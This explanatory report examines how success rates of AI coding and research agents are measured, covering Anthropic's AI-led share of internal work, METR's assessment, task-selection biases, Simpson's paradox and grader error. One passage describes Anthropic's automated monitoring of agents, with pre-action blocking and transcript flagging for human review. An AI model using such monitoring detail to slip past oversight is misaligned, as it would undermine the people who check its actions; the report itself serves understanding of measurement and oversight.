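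Anthropic bases its first measure on the work itself rather than on requests to an agent. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic organised the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the work in these categories is done and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned levels of automation.

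The levels come from Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. Epoch AI used the scale to rate its own list of tasks and calls such ratings "quite subjective". The table combines Epoch AI's definitions with Anthropic's August results. The "collaborates" entry in the last column follows from the other figures, since over 90% of the work was at that level or higher.

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's work |
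|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2: not used, marginal, assists | At most, speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do or drive most of the work and review everything | Under 10% |
| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks | Direct it closely, make the decisions and fit the pieces together | About 64% to 74% |
| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a broad request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result | About 26% |
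| 5: autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. The increase to 26% took six months.

The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a task that takes up a lot of people's time counts for more than a quick one. As a formula:

AI-led share = working time of the tasks that Claude leads ÷ working time of all tasks

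The share of work that Claude leads depends on when the working time is measured. Suppose a team spends 30 hours a week maintaining test software and 70 designing experiments. Claude then takes the lead on maintenance, which now needs only 5 hours of human attention. Claude leads 30% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only about 7% (5 of 75 hours) if they are weighted by the new ones. Weighting by current human time therefore undercounts the tasks that AI has taken over, so a fair measure needs weights from before the change or an estimate of how long people would take without AI.

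Sampling from written records can also miss decisions made in conversation. A researcher who drops a project after talking with someone at lunch may leave no trace of that decision in Slack. People probably make many of their most consequential decisions this way, with little involvement from agents, so missing them would make Claude's share of the work look larger than it is.

The measure also misses changes within a level. If Claude went from doing half of a task to doing 80% while an engineer still directed each step, the task would stay at "collaborates". A slightly larger change could then move all of the task's hours to "leads" at once. Some of the jump since February could come from many tasks moving to "leads" at about the same time, after a longer period of gradual improvement.

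### What "leads" requires

To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from start to finish after a person asks for the result in general terms. The person no longer breaks the job into steps or assembles the pieces, as they do at the "collaborates" level. But people still choose the task, supervise the work, correct Claude when it goes off course and decide whether to accept the result.

By Epoch AI's definition, the agent led the invoice bug task described earlier, because the developer made a broad request, the agent did the work and a colleague approved the result. But the task would not count as an unassisted success, because the developer answered a question and made a correction. For this reason alone, Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things.

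If the developer had instead asked the agent to find the tax function, read its explanation, told it which line to change and then asked for a test, the task would have been at the "collaborates" level. The agent might have written the same code, but the level would differ because the developer, not the agent, would have decided what to do next.

Anthropic describes a case from its own work in which Claude diagnosed and fixed a broken pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have spent only a minute on this, but had to decide whether the change would affect other people's work.

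Whether a task is rated "leads" or "autonomous" can therefore depend on company policy as well as on Claude's ability. If Anthropic let Claude deploy such fixes without asking, some tasks might move from level 4 to level 5 with no change to the model. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in August, so people still had a real part in every category it measured. This doesn't show that Claude would have failed wherever a person gave approval.

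Anthropic automates much of its monitoring of agents, and supervising a task at this level doesn't require an engineer to watch every action. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and that a system which checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so highest-priority transcripts go to human reviewers. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so an engineer still has to notice ordinary mistakes such as a badly designed experiment.

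### What METR could see inside Anthropic

The scale and method are public, so outsiders can judge whether the definition of "leads" is sensible, but they can't see the 15,000 tasks, the weights or the evidence behind each rating. The raters are Anthropic's own models, and a second Claude may make the same errors as the first.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Globaia's summary, METR's staff had access to internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with employees between August and October.

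METR found that Anthropic's recent improvement on well-specified tasks was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration in October to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment, and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

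METR's findings support the most cautious part of Anthropic's account, which places no work at level 5. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up in research comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. The findings don't confirm the 26% figure, because research could speed up by the same amount whether Claude led more or less of the work.

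Staff reports are harder to reconcile with that share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August had needed no human time, people would still have had 74% of their old workload, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. To reach 12 times, they would also have had to do the remaining work about nine times as fast.

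That would be possible if "collaborates" covers very large savings of time, or if Claude's share has grown a lot since August. The employees may also be overestimating. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

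Cotra finds a figure of that size plausible for a different reason. Agents speed up researchers' work but don't supply the computing power that experiments need, so labour has to speed up much more than overall progress. Using a simple economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Sustaining that pace takes more, perhaps a tenfold increase, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends on the assumed model as well as on METR's measurement.

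METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and did so for most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say whether important findings depended on removed material, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's judgement of it. Even with full access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

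Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their work would include tracking measures such as the AI-led share. To test that figure, they could draw a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks at random, ask the people who did the work what Claude had contributed, and rate the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

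## How does the choice of tasks change the rate?

A success rate is an average over a set of tasks, so the same agent can score high on one set and low on another. Some testers, such as METR, fix the tasks in advance. In real work, users choose which tasks to hand to the agent, and these are called delegated tasks. Testers and users both tend to choose tasks that suit agents, which raises the rate, but both can also choose tasks that lower it.

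### Which tasks testers choose

A tester needs tasks that an agent can begin from written instructions, finish without talking to anyone and submit for scoring. Fixing the invoice bug would qualify once somebody had written down whether old invoices should change. Deciding whether the firm should replace its billing system would not qualify, because it might take a year to find out whether the decision was right.

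Wang and colleagues studied how closely benchmarks match real work. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. A language model then matched a sample of these tasks to the O\*NET database, using data on 1,016 American occupations. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about nine times out of ten.

Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with only 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields accounted for just 1.4% and 0.3% of the tasks. The team attributes this to convenience, since testers prefer work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to verify.

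Leaving legal tasks out of a coding benchmark matters only if someone uses the coding rate to predict how much of other people's work AI will take over. But benchmarks also leave out part of a programmer's own job. They mostly test looking up information and working with computers, and seldom test dealing with other people, which most jobs require. In the runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents did better at self-contained work than at coordinating with others. A rate that leaves out coordination is therefore probably higher than the agent's rate would be on a developer's whole job.

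Testers also lower the rate by removing easy tasks, because a task that every model completes can't show which model is better. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on a day's work in a small simulated organisation, includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a benchmark whose creators used language models to make professionals' tasks harder. Epoch AI says it is unclear how unrepresentative of actual work this made the tasks.

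Filtering like this can change the rate a lot. Suppose testers write 200 tasks and an agent completes 150 of them, a rate of 75%. If the testers then drop 100 tasks that no model failed, the agent has completed 50 of the remaining 100, and its rate falls to 50%.

The filter can also favour some models over others. Three of the four models used to select the *CoworkerBench* tasks were among the eleven that the researchers later evaluated. Some tasks are in the benchmark only because one of those three models failed them, and the researchers acknowledge that this may favour the other models.

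### Which tasks users delegate

Suppose a developer has 100 jobs to do in a month and expects an agent to manage 40 of them. The developer delegates those 40 and the agent completes 32, a success rate of 80%. If the developer had also delegated the other 60, the agent might have completed only 12 of those, for a rate of 44% over all 100 jobs. A company that wants to know how much of its developers' work an agent could take over needs the 44% figure, but it can only calculate the 80% from its logs.

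The gap widens as developers get better at predicting what the agent can do. A developer who predicted perfectly would delegate exactly the 44 jobs the agent can complete, and the same agent's success rate in the logs would be 100%.

Users can also lower the rate. Some developers turn to an agent only when they are stuck, so it gets their hardest problems. Others try it on very ambitious jobs because they lose little if it fails.

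Users seem to have become more ambitious during 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use OpenAI's Codex. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

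These figures describe users rather than requests, so they could rise just because people used Codex more often. If 1% of all requests are for eight-hour jobs, someone who sends 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. The figures are good evidence that more people now try long tasks, but they don't measure what share of tasks are long.

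That share also depends on what the publisher counts as a task. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People tend to start with the main job and follow up with small refinements. A publisher that counts every message as a task will therefore report a larger share of short tasks than one that counts whole conversations.

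In some benchmarks, both users and testers influence which tasks are included. *SWE-Together* (2026) starts from recorded sessions in which real users worked with coding agents, so it includes only work that somebody thought worth delegating. Its creators keep only the sessions whose goals they can reproduce on their own machines and check. These tasks are closer to everyday use than invented ones, but the selection would probably exclude a session that depended on a company's live database.

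### How a better agent can get a lower rate

When users delegate harder work, an agent's overall rate can fall even though the agent has improved at everything. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of short tasks × success rate on short tasks) + (share of long tasks × success rate on long tasks)

Suppose a company's agent completes 70% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and 80% of the tasks are short. The overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Six months later, a new model completes 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. Developers notice the improvement and delegate many more long tasks, so only 40% of the tasks are now short. The overall rate falls to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

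To separate the agent's improvement from the change in tasks, the company can reweight the new success rates using the old mix of tasks. This gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

| | Before | After | After, reweighted to the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of short tasks | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate on short tasks | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of long tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate on long tasks | 20% | 30% | 30% |
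| Overall rate | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The agent's improvement raised the overall success rate by ten percentage points, while the change in the mix of tasks lowered it by twenty. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the fall from 60% to 50% might cancel the subscription even though the agent had become more useful. If a short task takes a person one hour and a long one takes eight, the agent used to complete 88 hours of human work per 100 tasks and now completes 176.

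The company could also apply the old success rates to the new mix, which gives an improvement from 40% to 50%, again 10 points. The two methods agree here because success rose by 10 points on both kinds of task. If success had stayed at 70% on short tasks and risen from 20% to 40% on long ones, the improvement would be 4 points with the old mix and 12 with the new one. A publisher that reweights its figures should therefore say which mix it used.

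### What sorting by length leaves in place

OpenAI largely avoids this reversal in its own research figures by reporting two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks separately. But it cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and that can also happen within either time range.

Suppose an agent completes 60% of three-hour tasks with clear instructions and 20% of those with vague ones. At first, a quarter of the three-hour tasks that developers delegate to it have clear instructions, so its success rate is 30%. The developers then learn to delegate mainly clear tasks, until these make up three-quarters of the total. The success rate rises to 50%, although the agent has not improved and each task still takes a person three hours.

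A publisher could also sort tasks by clarity, programming language, type of work and so on. Each extra division leaves fewer tasks in each group, so chance affects the rates more. No sorting would capture every difference, either. A developer may delegate one bug and keep another because of an unrecorded hunch about which one the agent can handle.

A better solution is to keep the tasks the same. A company could save a random sample of the tasks its developers delegated in March, with the code as it stood then, and run October's agent on them. Any improvement would then come from the agent, its harness or its budget. But the result would apply only to the work developers delegated in March.

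### When a model guesses the human time

Another weakness of sorting delegated tasks by length is that usually nobody has timed a person doing them, so companies ask an AI model to estimate the human time. In the Codex study, Johnston and colleagues asked gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, how many minutes of active work an experienced person would need to fulfil the user's request without AI, excluding waiting time and approvals.

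Johnston and colleagues tested these estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website that records how quickly people solve each problem. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the website's difficulty scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The model usually predicted longer times than those recorded. They think this is partly because the fastest solvers are mostly competitive programmers, who are much quicker than a typical experienced developer.

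The test supports the study's conclusion that the model can tell simple tasks from complicated ones, but it is weak evidence that a task the model estimates at eight hours would take eight hours. Codeforces problems are self-contained and fully described, whereas a request to Codex may depend on thousands of lines of existing code and on details the user didn't mention. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which summarises the study, calls the time thresholds "directional rather than exact".

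Different models also estimate different times for the same work. Epoch AI had three leading models, each from a different company, estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce changes merged into Codex's public code. The models agreed closely on which changes would take longer, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98, but for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In a test on 20 changes, making the models think for longer changed the median estimate by only about 10%, so more thinking probably wouldn't remove the disagreement.

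A difference of 2.5 times is large compared with OpenAI's groups, each of which spans only a factor of two. If one model estimates that a task takes two hours, another could estimate five, which would move the task from the two-to-four-hour group to the four-to-eight-hour group.

As with METR's human times, if every estimate is too long by the same factor, the trend doesn't change, as long as the publisher keeps using the same model to make the estimates. If it switches to a newer model partway through, tasks will move between groups and the rates may jump. The publisher can avoid this by re-estimating all the old tasks with the new model.

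Random errors in task length, which make METR's fitted curve too flat, also distort the success rates for groups of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, but one in five of the tasks labelled long is really short. The measured success rate for tasks labelled long will be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. The same errors put some long tasks in the short group and make its rate too low.

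If an agent gives up early, a model that reads the whole session might underestimate how long a person would have needed, because the record is short. Failures on long tasks would then be counted among short tasks, and the agent's success rate on long tasks would look too high. A publisher can guard against this by showing the model only the user's request and the original code.

The best check would be to pay people to do a random sample of the delegated tasks and time them. METR has compared models' time estimates with people's and, according to Epoch AI, found that they were consistently within a factor of two to three of each other. Epoch AI warns that this result doesn't transfer directly to its own figures, because METR's models read full records of the agents' sessions, while Epoch AI's read the finished code changes. The human figures were also estimates, so the comparison can't show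 how far either group was from the real times.

### A simulated company with scattered requirements

Some testers have tried to include the messy parts of work that benchmarks usually leave out. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 software assignments, each based on a different real project. The agent works in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who each have particular responsibilities and know only part of what the agent needs. It has to find out what to build, resolve conflicting information and write the code, which hidden tests then check.

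*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes assignments in which the agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The rest of the requirements are spread across a project board, documents, old chats and, on average, about six colleagues. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

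The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour, but GPT-6 Astra completed only eight of the 101 assignments and Opus 5.5 only seven. No other model completed more than one.

Missing information explained only some of the failed tests. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests, about 16 percentage points more than before, but completed the same number of assignments. The size of the assignments probably explains much of this result. If an assignment has 20 separate requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time.

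When Opus 5.5 first asked about an item on the project board, it went to the responsible colleague 93% of the time on average, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it often failed to follow up. Cornelißen reports that in 153 of 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement.

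A benchmark with complete instructions and one small change per task would reveal few of these failures. SWE-CoWork's assignments are both messier and much larger than those in most coding benchmarks, so it can't show how much each difference lowers the rate. Another language model simulates the colleagues, and real colleagues might give vaguer answers, or might notice that the agent had forgotten something and remind it.

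Unlike most unassisted success rates, SWE-CoWork's completion rate doesn't count colleagues' answers against the agent, because asking questions is part of the assignment.

Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes a similar gap in a test where the payments company Stripe had coding agents build payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

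### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) based the tasks in *Remote Labor Index* on work that people had already done, mostly for money. They recruited experienced freelancers through the job platform Upwork, bought samples of their past projects, and added some from other sources. The final index has 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a human professional's finished work.

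The professionals reported that the projects took them 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of projects that pass the automation rate.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. Based on length alone, GPT-5 would have about a 20% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task, using a logistic curve with METR's horizon for it at the time (2 hours and 17 minutes) and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example. The slope is only illustrative, but the gap between 20% and 1.7% is large enough to suggest that the kind of work and the standard of quality mattered as well as the length.

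The agents' failures support this. Evaluators judged 45.6% of submissions to be poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, or floor plans that didn't match the supplied sketches. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval, and agents also did well at coding interactive charts.

Thirteen months later, the best result on the index had risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Anthropic reported that score for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. As long as the projects and the evaluators' standards stayed the same, a changing mix of tasks can't explain the rise. This is the main advantage of fixed tasks over delegated ones.

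Fixed projects can still be unrepresentative. Mazeika and colleagues show that their projects took a similar amount of time to a random sample of Upwork jobs, so the index is realistic in project length. But they excluded work that they couldn't easily evaluate through a website, which ruled out back-end development, the programming behind the screens that users see. They also excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and they say that an agent with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. The invoice bug would have been excluded both because it was a back-end problem and because the agent had to ask the developer about old invoices.

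## Who decides whether the task was completed?

Two testers who agree on the tasks and on what counts as help can still report different completion rates if they use different graders. The same grader can also give very different results under different standards. On SWE-CoWork, for example, the best agents passed most of the tests but completed few of the assignments.

A grader can accept work that isn't finished, which makes the rate too high, or reject work that is, which makes it too low.

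| Grader | What it can miss | Usual effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Faults that nobody wrote a test for, and valid solutions that the test's author didn't expect | Too high, occasionally too low |
| A project's decision to merge | Faults in code that nobody read, and good work that nobody reviewed | Too high or too low, depending on the project |
| Expert review | Usable work that falls short of the expert's standard or taste | Often too low |
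| An AI model reading the session | Faults that the session doesn't show, and repairs made later | Often too high |

### What hidden tests leave out

A hidden test for the invoice bug might add up three $1.04 items and check that the tax comes to 31 cents. An agent could pass it with a change that also makes the firm refund the wrong amounts on old invoices. The test could also be too strict. If it calls a new function by the name the original developer chose, a correct fix that uses a different name will fail. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests often have this problem, because developers write them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution.

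In an August 2025 study, METR compared test results with human judgement on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the study provides very little evidence about work that passes tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly resolve the issue. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get each of the four ready. The agent had saved some work, but a success rate based on tests would have counted all four tasks as finished.

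### What maintainers reject

A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects that scores each proposed fix with tests from the original human fix. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

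The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Expert reviewers evidently often disagree with one another or with their own project's past decisions. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

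The choice of grader had an even larger effect on the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. These horizons are less reliable than METR's usual ones because the benchmark has a narrow range of task lengths.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid work. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so benchmarks without such screening may reject more valid work.

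The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable changes, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, but METR told them not to reject a change for lacking tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, and its successors may do better. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR compared only the best model of each period.

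One remedy is to have maintainers write down their standards in advance. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means for their own projects, spending about 40 hours on each task. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's grading wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how such agents score.

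The benchmark's main score is also easy to mistake for a success rate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each submission earns points on a weighted list of criteria but scores zero if it fails any essential one. A score of 60 could mean an agent earned 60% of the points on every task, or full marks on 60% of tasks and nothing on the rest. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, which is the figure to compare with other success rates.

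### When nobody reads the change

Researchers can calculate a merge rate without paying any reviewers, because public projects record what happened to every pull request:

merge rate = pull requests merged ÷ pull requests opened

Merging is not a good measure of success when no knowledgeable person reads the change first, and often nobody does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. There was no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and only AI tools had reviewed another 22.7%. A person took some part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%, but that could be just a "thanks" or an instruction to an agent.

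A missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since the developer who set the task may have checked it before merging and left no comment. Pull requests from people can lack a recorded review too. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 34.5% of the people's had none, compared with 28.9% of the agents'. Many of the other projects that use agents probably just have little formal review.

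If a project's maintainers merge 95 of 100 agent changes without reading them, the 95% merge rate reflects their review habits, and we learn almost nothing about the agent from it. Maintainers of another project who read every change carefully and merge 60 of 100 may be getting better work.

Review habits also change over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 34% of code repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, and 13% did in February 2026. If the merge rate fell over those months, the agents might have got worse, or people might have started checking their work.

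Whether a change is accepted may also depend on who reviews it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, reports that 68.4% of those reviewed only by people were merged, compared with 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools. This doesn't show that human review makes a change more likely to be merged, because people may review the changes they already want and leave the rest to the tools.

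A merge rate can also understate how many tasks an agent completed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 247 agent and 128 human pull requests meant to make software run faster, all from repositories that had both kinds. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Without outside approval, projects merged 61% of the human pull requests, mostly because the authors merged their own, but only 12% of the agent ones.

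Worse code may explain some of the difference in approval, but not all of it. In the crewAI project, an agent's pull request to delete two lines stalled. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

A project may also reject good work because somebody else has already fixed the problem. One study of rejected agent pull requests found that only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent.

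### Do agents' changes need more fixing later?

Faults sometimes appear only after a change is merged into the main program. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents, from December 2024 to July 2025, to see how many needed a fix afterwards.

They counted a later pull request as a possible fix if it was in the same repository, was labelled as a fix, was merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Many of these had nothing to do with the original change, so an AI model read each pair and decided whether the second pull request corrected something the first had introduced. Of the agent changes they could follow for a full 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had one that the model confirmed.

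Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human changes from the same period. Confirmed fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes. Because fixes were rare, this means agent changes were about 1.6 times as likely to need one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so agent changes could be only slightly more likely to need a fix, or more than twice as likely.

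The low fix rate is compatible with METR's finding that maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass tests. This study included only merged changes, and maintainers may leave clumsy code in place for years if it works. The method also misses many repairs. In the invoice example, a second developer corrected the sales report nine days after the merge. If the report's code was in a different file from the tax function, the study would not have counted that correction as a fix.

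The absence of later fixes does not show that the code was correct. People can only fix the faults they notice, and a fault in a rarely used feature may go unnoticed for months.

The same agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 confirmed fixes. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or automated tools opened the remaining 3%. The data don't show who found each fault, so these repairs are weak evidence that agents finish their work unaided. A developer may have spent an hour tracking down a wrong total before telling the agent to correct it, and the fix would still count as the agent's.

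### Research judged by the people who did it first

Tests are of little use when the task is to answer an open research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "shadow evaluation" instead. Researchers give an agent the main question of a good but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade what the agent produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

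They tried this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and more money for computing.

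The agents did nearly all of the engineering alone. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to work around a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most collaborators expected, since nine of eleven had predicted before the results came out that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve.

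The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the original authors gave the two papers a 2 and a 1. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the second project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It used the remaining 110 hours or so to argue that no method of the kind requested could work, a conclusion that the author who graded the paper called "a huge leap".

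The experts counted neither of the two attempts as a success, though a grader that checked only whether the experiments ran and a paper was produced would have passed both.

But experts can be too harsh. These graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions their own way, so they may have undervalued a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for any grader to reject them. Most of the same problems appeared when the team repeated one project with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The study covered only two research questions, and more capable models have come out since.

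Expert judgement would be noisy even without these biases. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run of the process. A shadow evaluation with one grader per paper can identify very bad work but would be a poor way to tell whether one agent is slightly better than another.

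### AI models as graders

Experts are also too expensive to grade thousands of sessions, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models to judge success in their internal data. A model can read a session in seconds, but it mostly relies on what the session contains. If the invoice agent reports that all tests pass and the developer replies "great, thanks", an AI grader will probably record a success even though the sales report is still wrong, because nothing in the session would reveal the error.

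AI graders also tend to be lenient. In the shadow evaluations, a copy of the agent's model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested agents that carry out transactions for customers, reports that an AI grader found no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23.

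Models can judge a narrow question well when they are given the relevant evidence. The model that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used to confirm fixes agreed with a human about as often as two humans agreed with each other. But it only had to compare two changes to the same file, which is much easier than judging whether an agent did everything a developer wanted.

If we know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, we can correct for them. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 35% of sessions. The grader recognises 90% of the successes, a share called its sensitivity, and 80% of the failures, called its specificity. It therefore counts the other 20% of failures as successes:

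reported rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity))

= (0.35 × 0.9) + (0.65 × 0.2) = 0.315 + 0.13 = 0.445

The company would report 44.5%, almost ten percentage points too high, although its grader is right most of the time. The false successes outnumber the missed ones because there are more failures to misjudge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends rearranging this equation to recover the true rate, a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

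true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.445 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.245 ÷ 0.7 = 0.35

METR's adjustment for its maintainers is a special case of this formula. Dividing by 68% treats the maintainers as graders who accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they sometimes accepted bad changes, the models' true rates would be lower than METR's adjusted ones.

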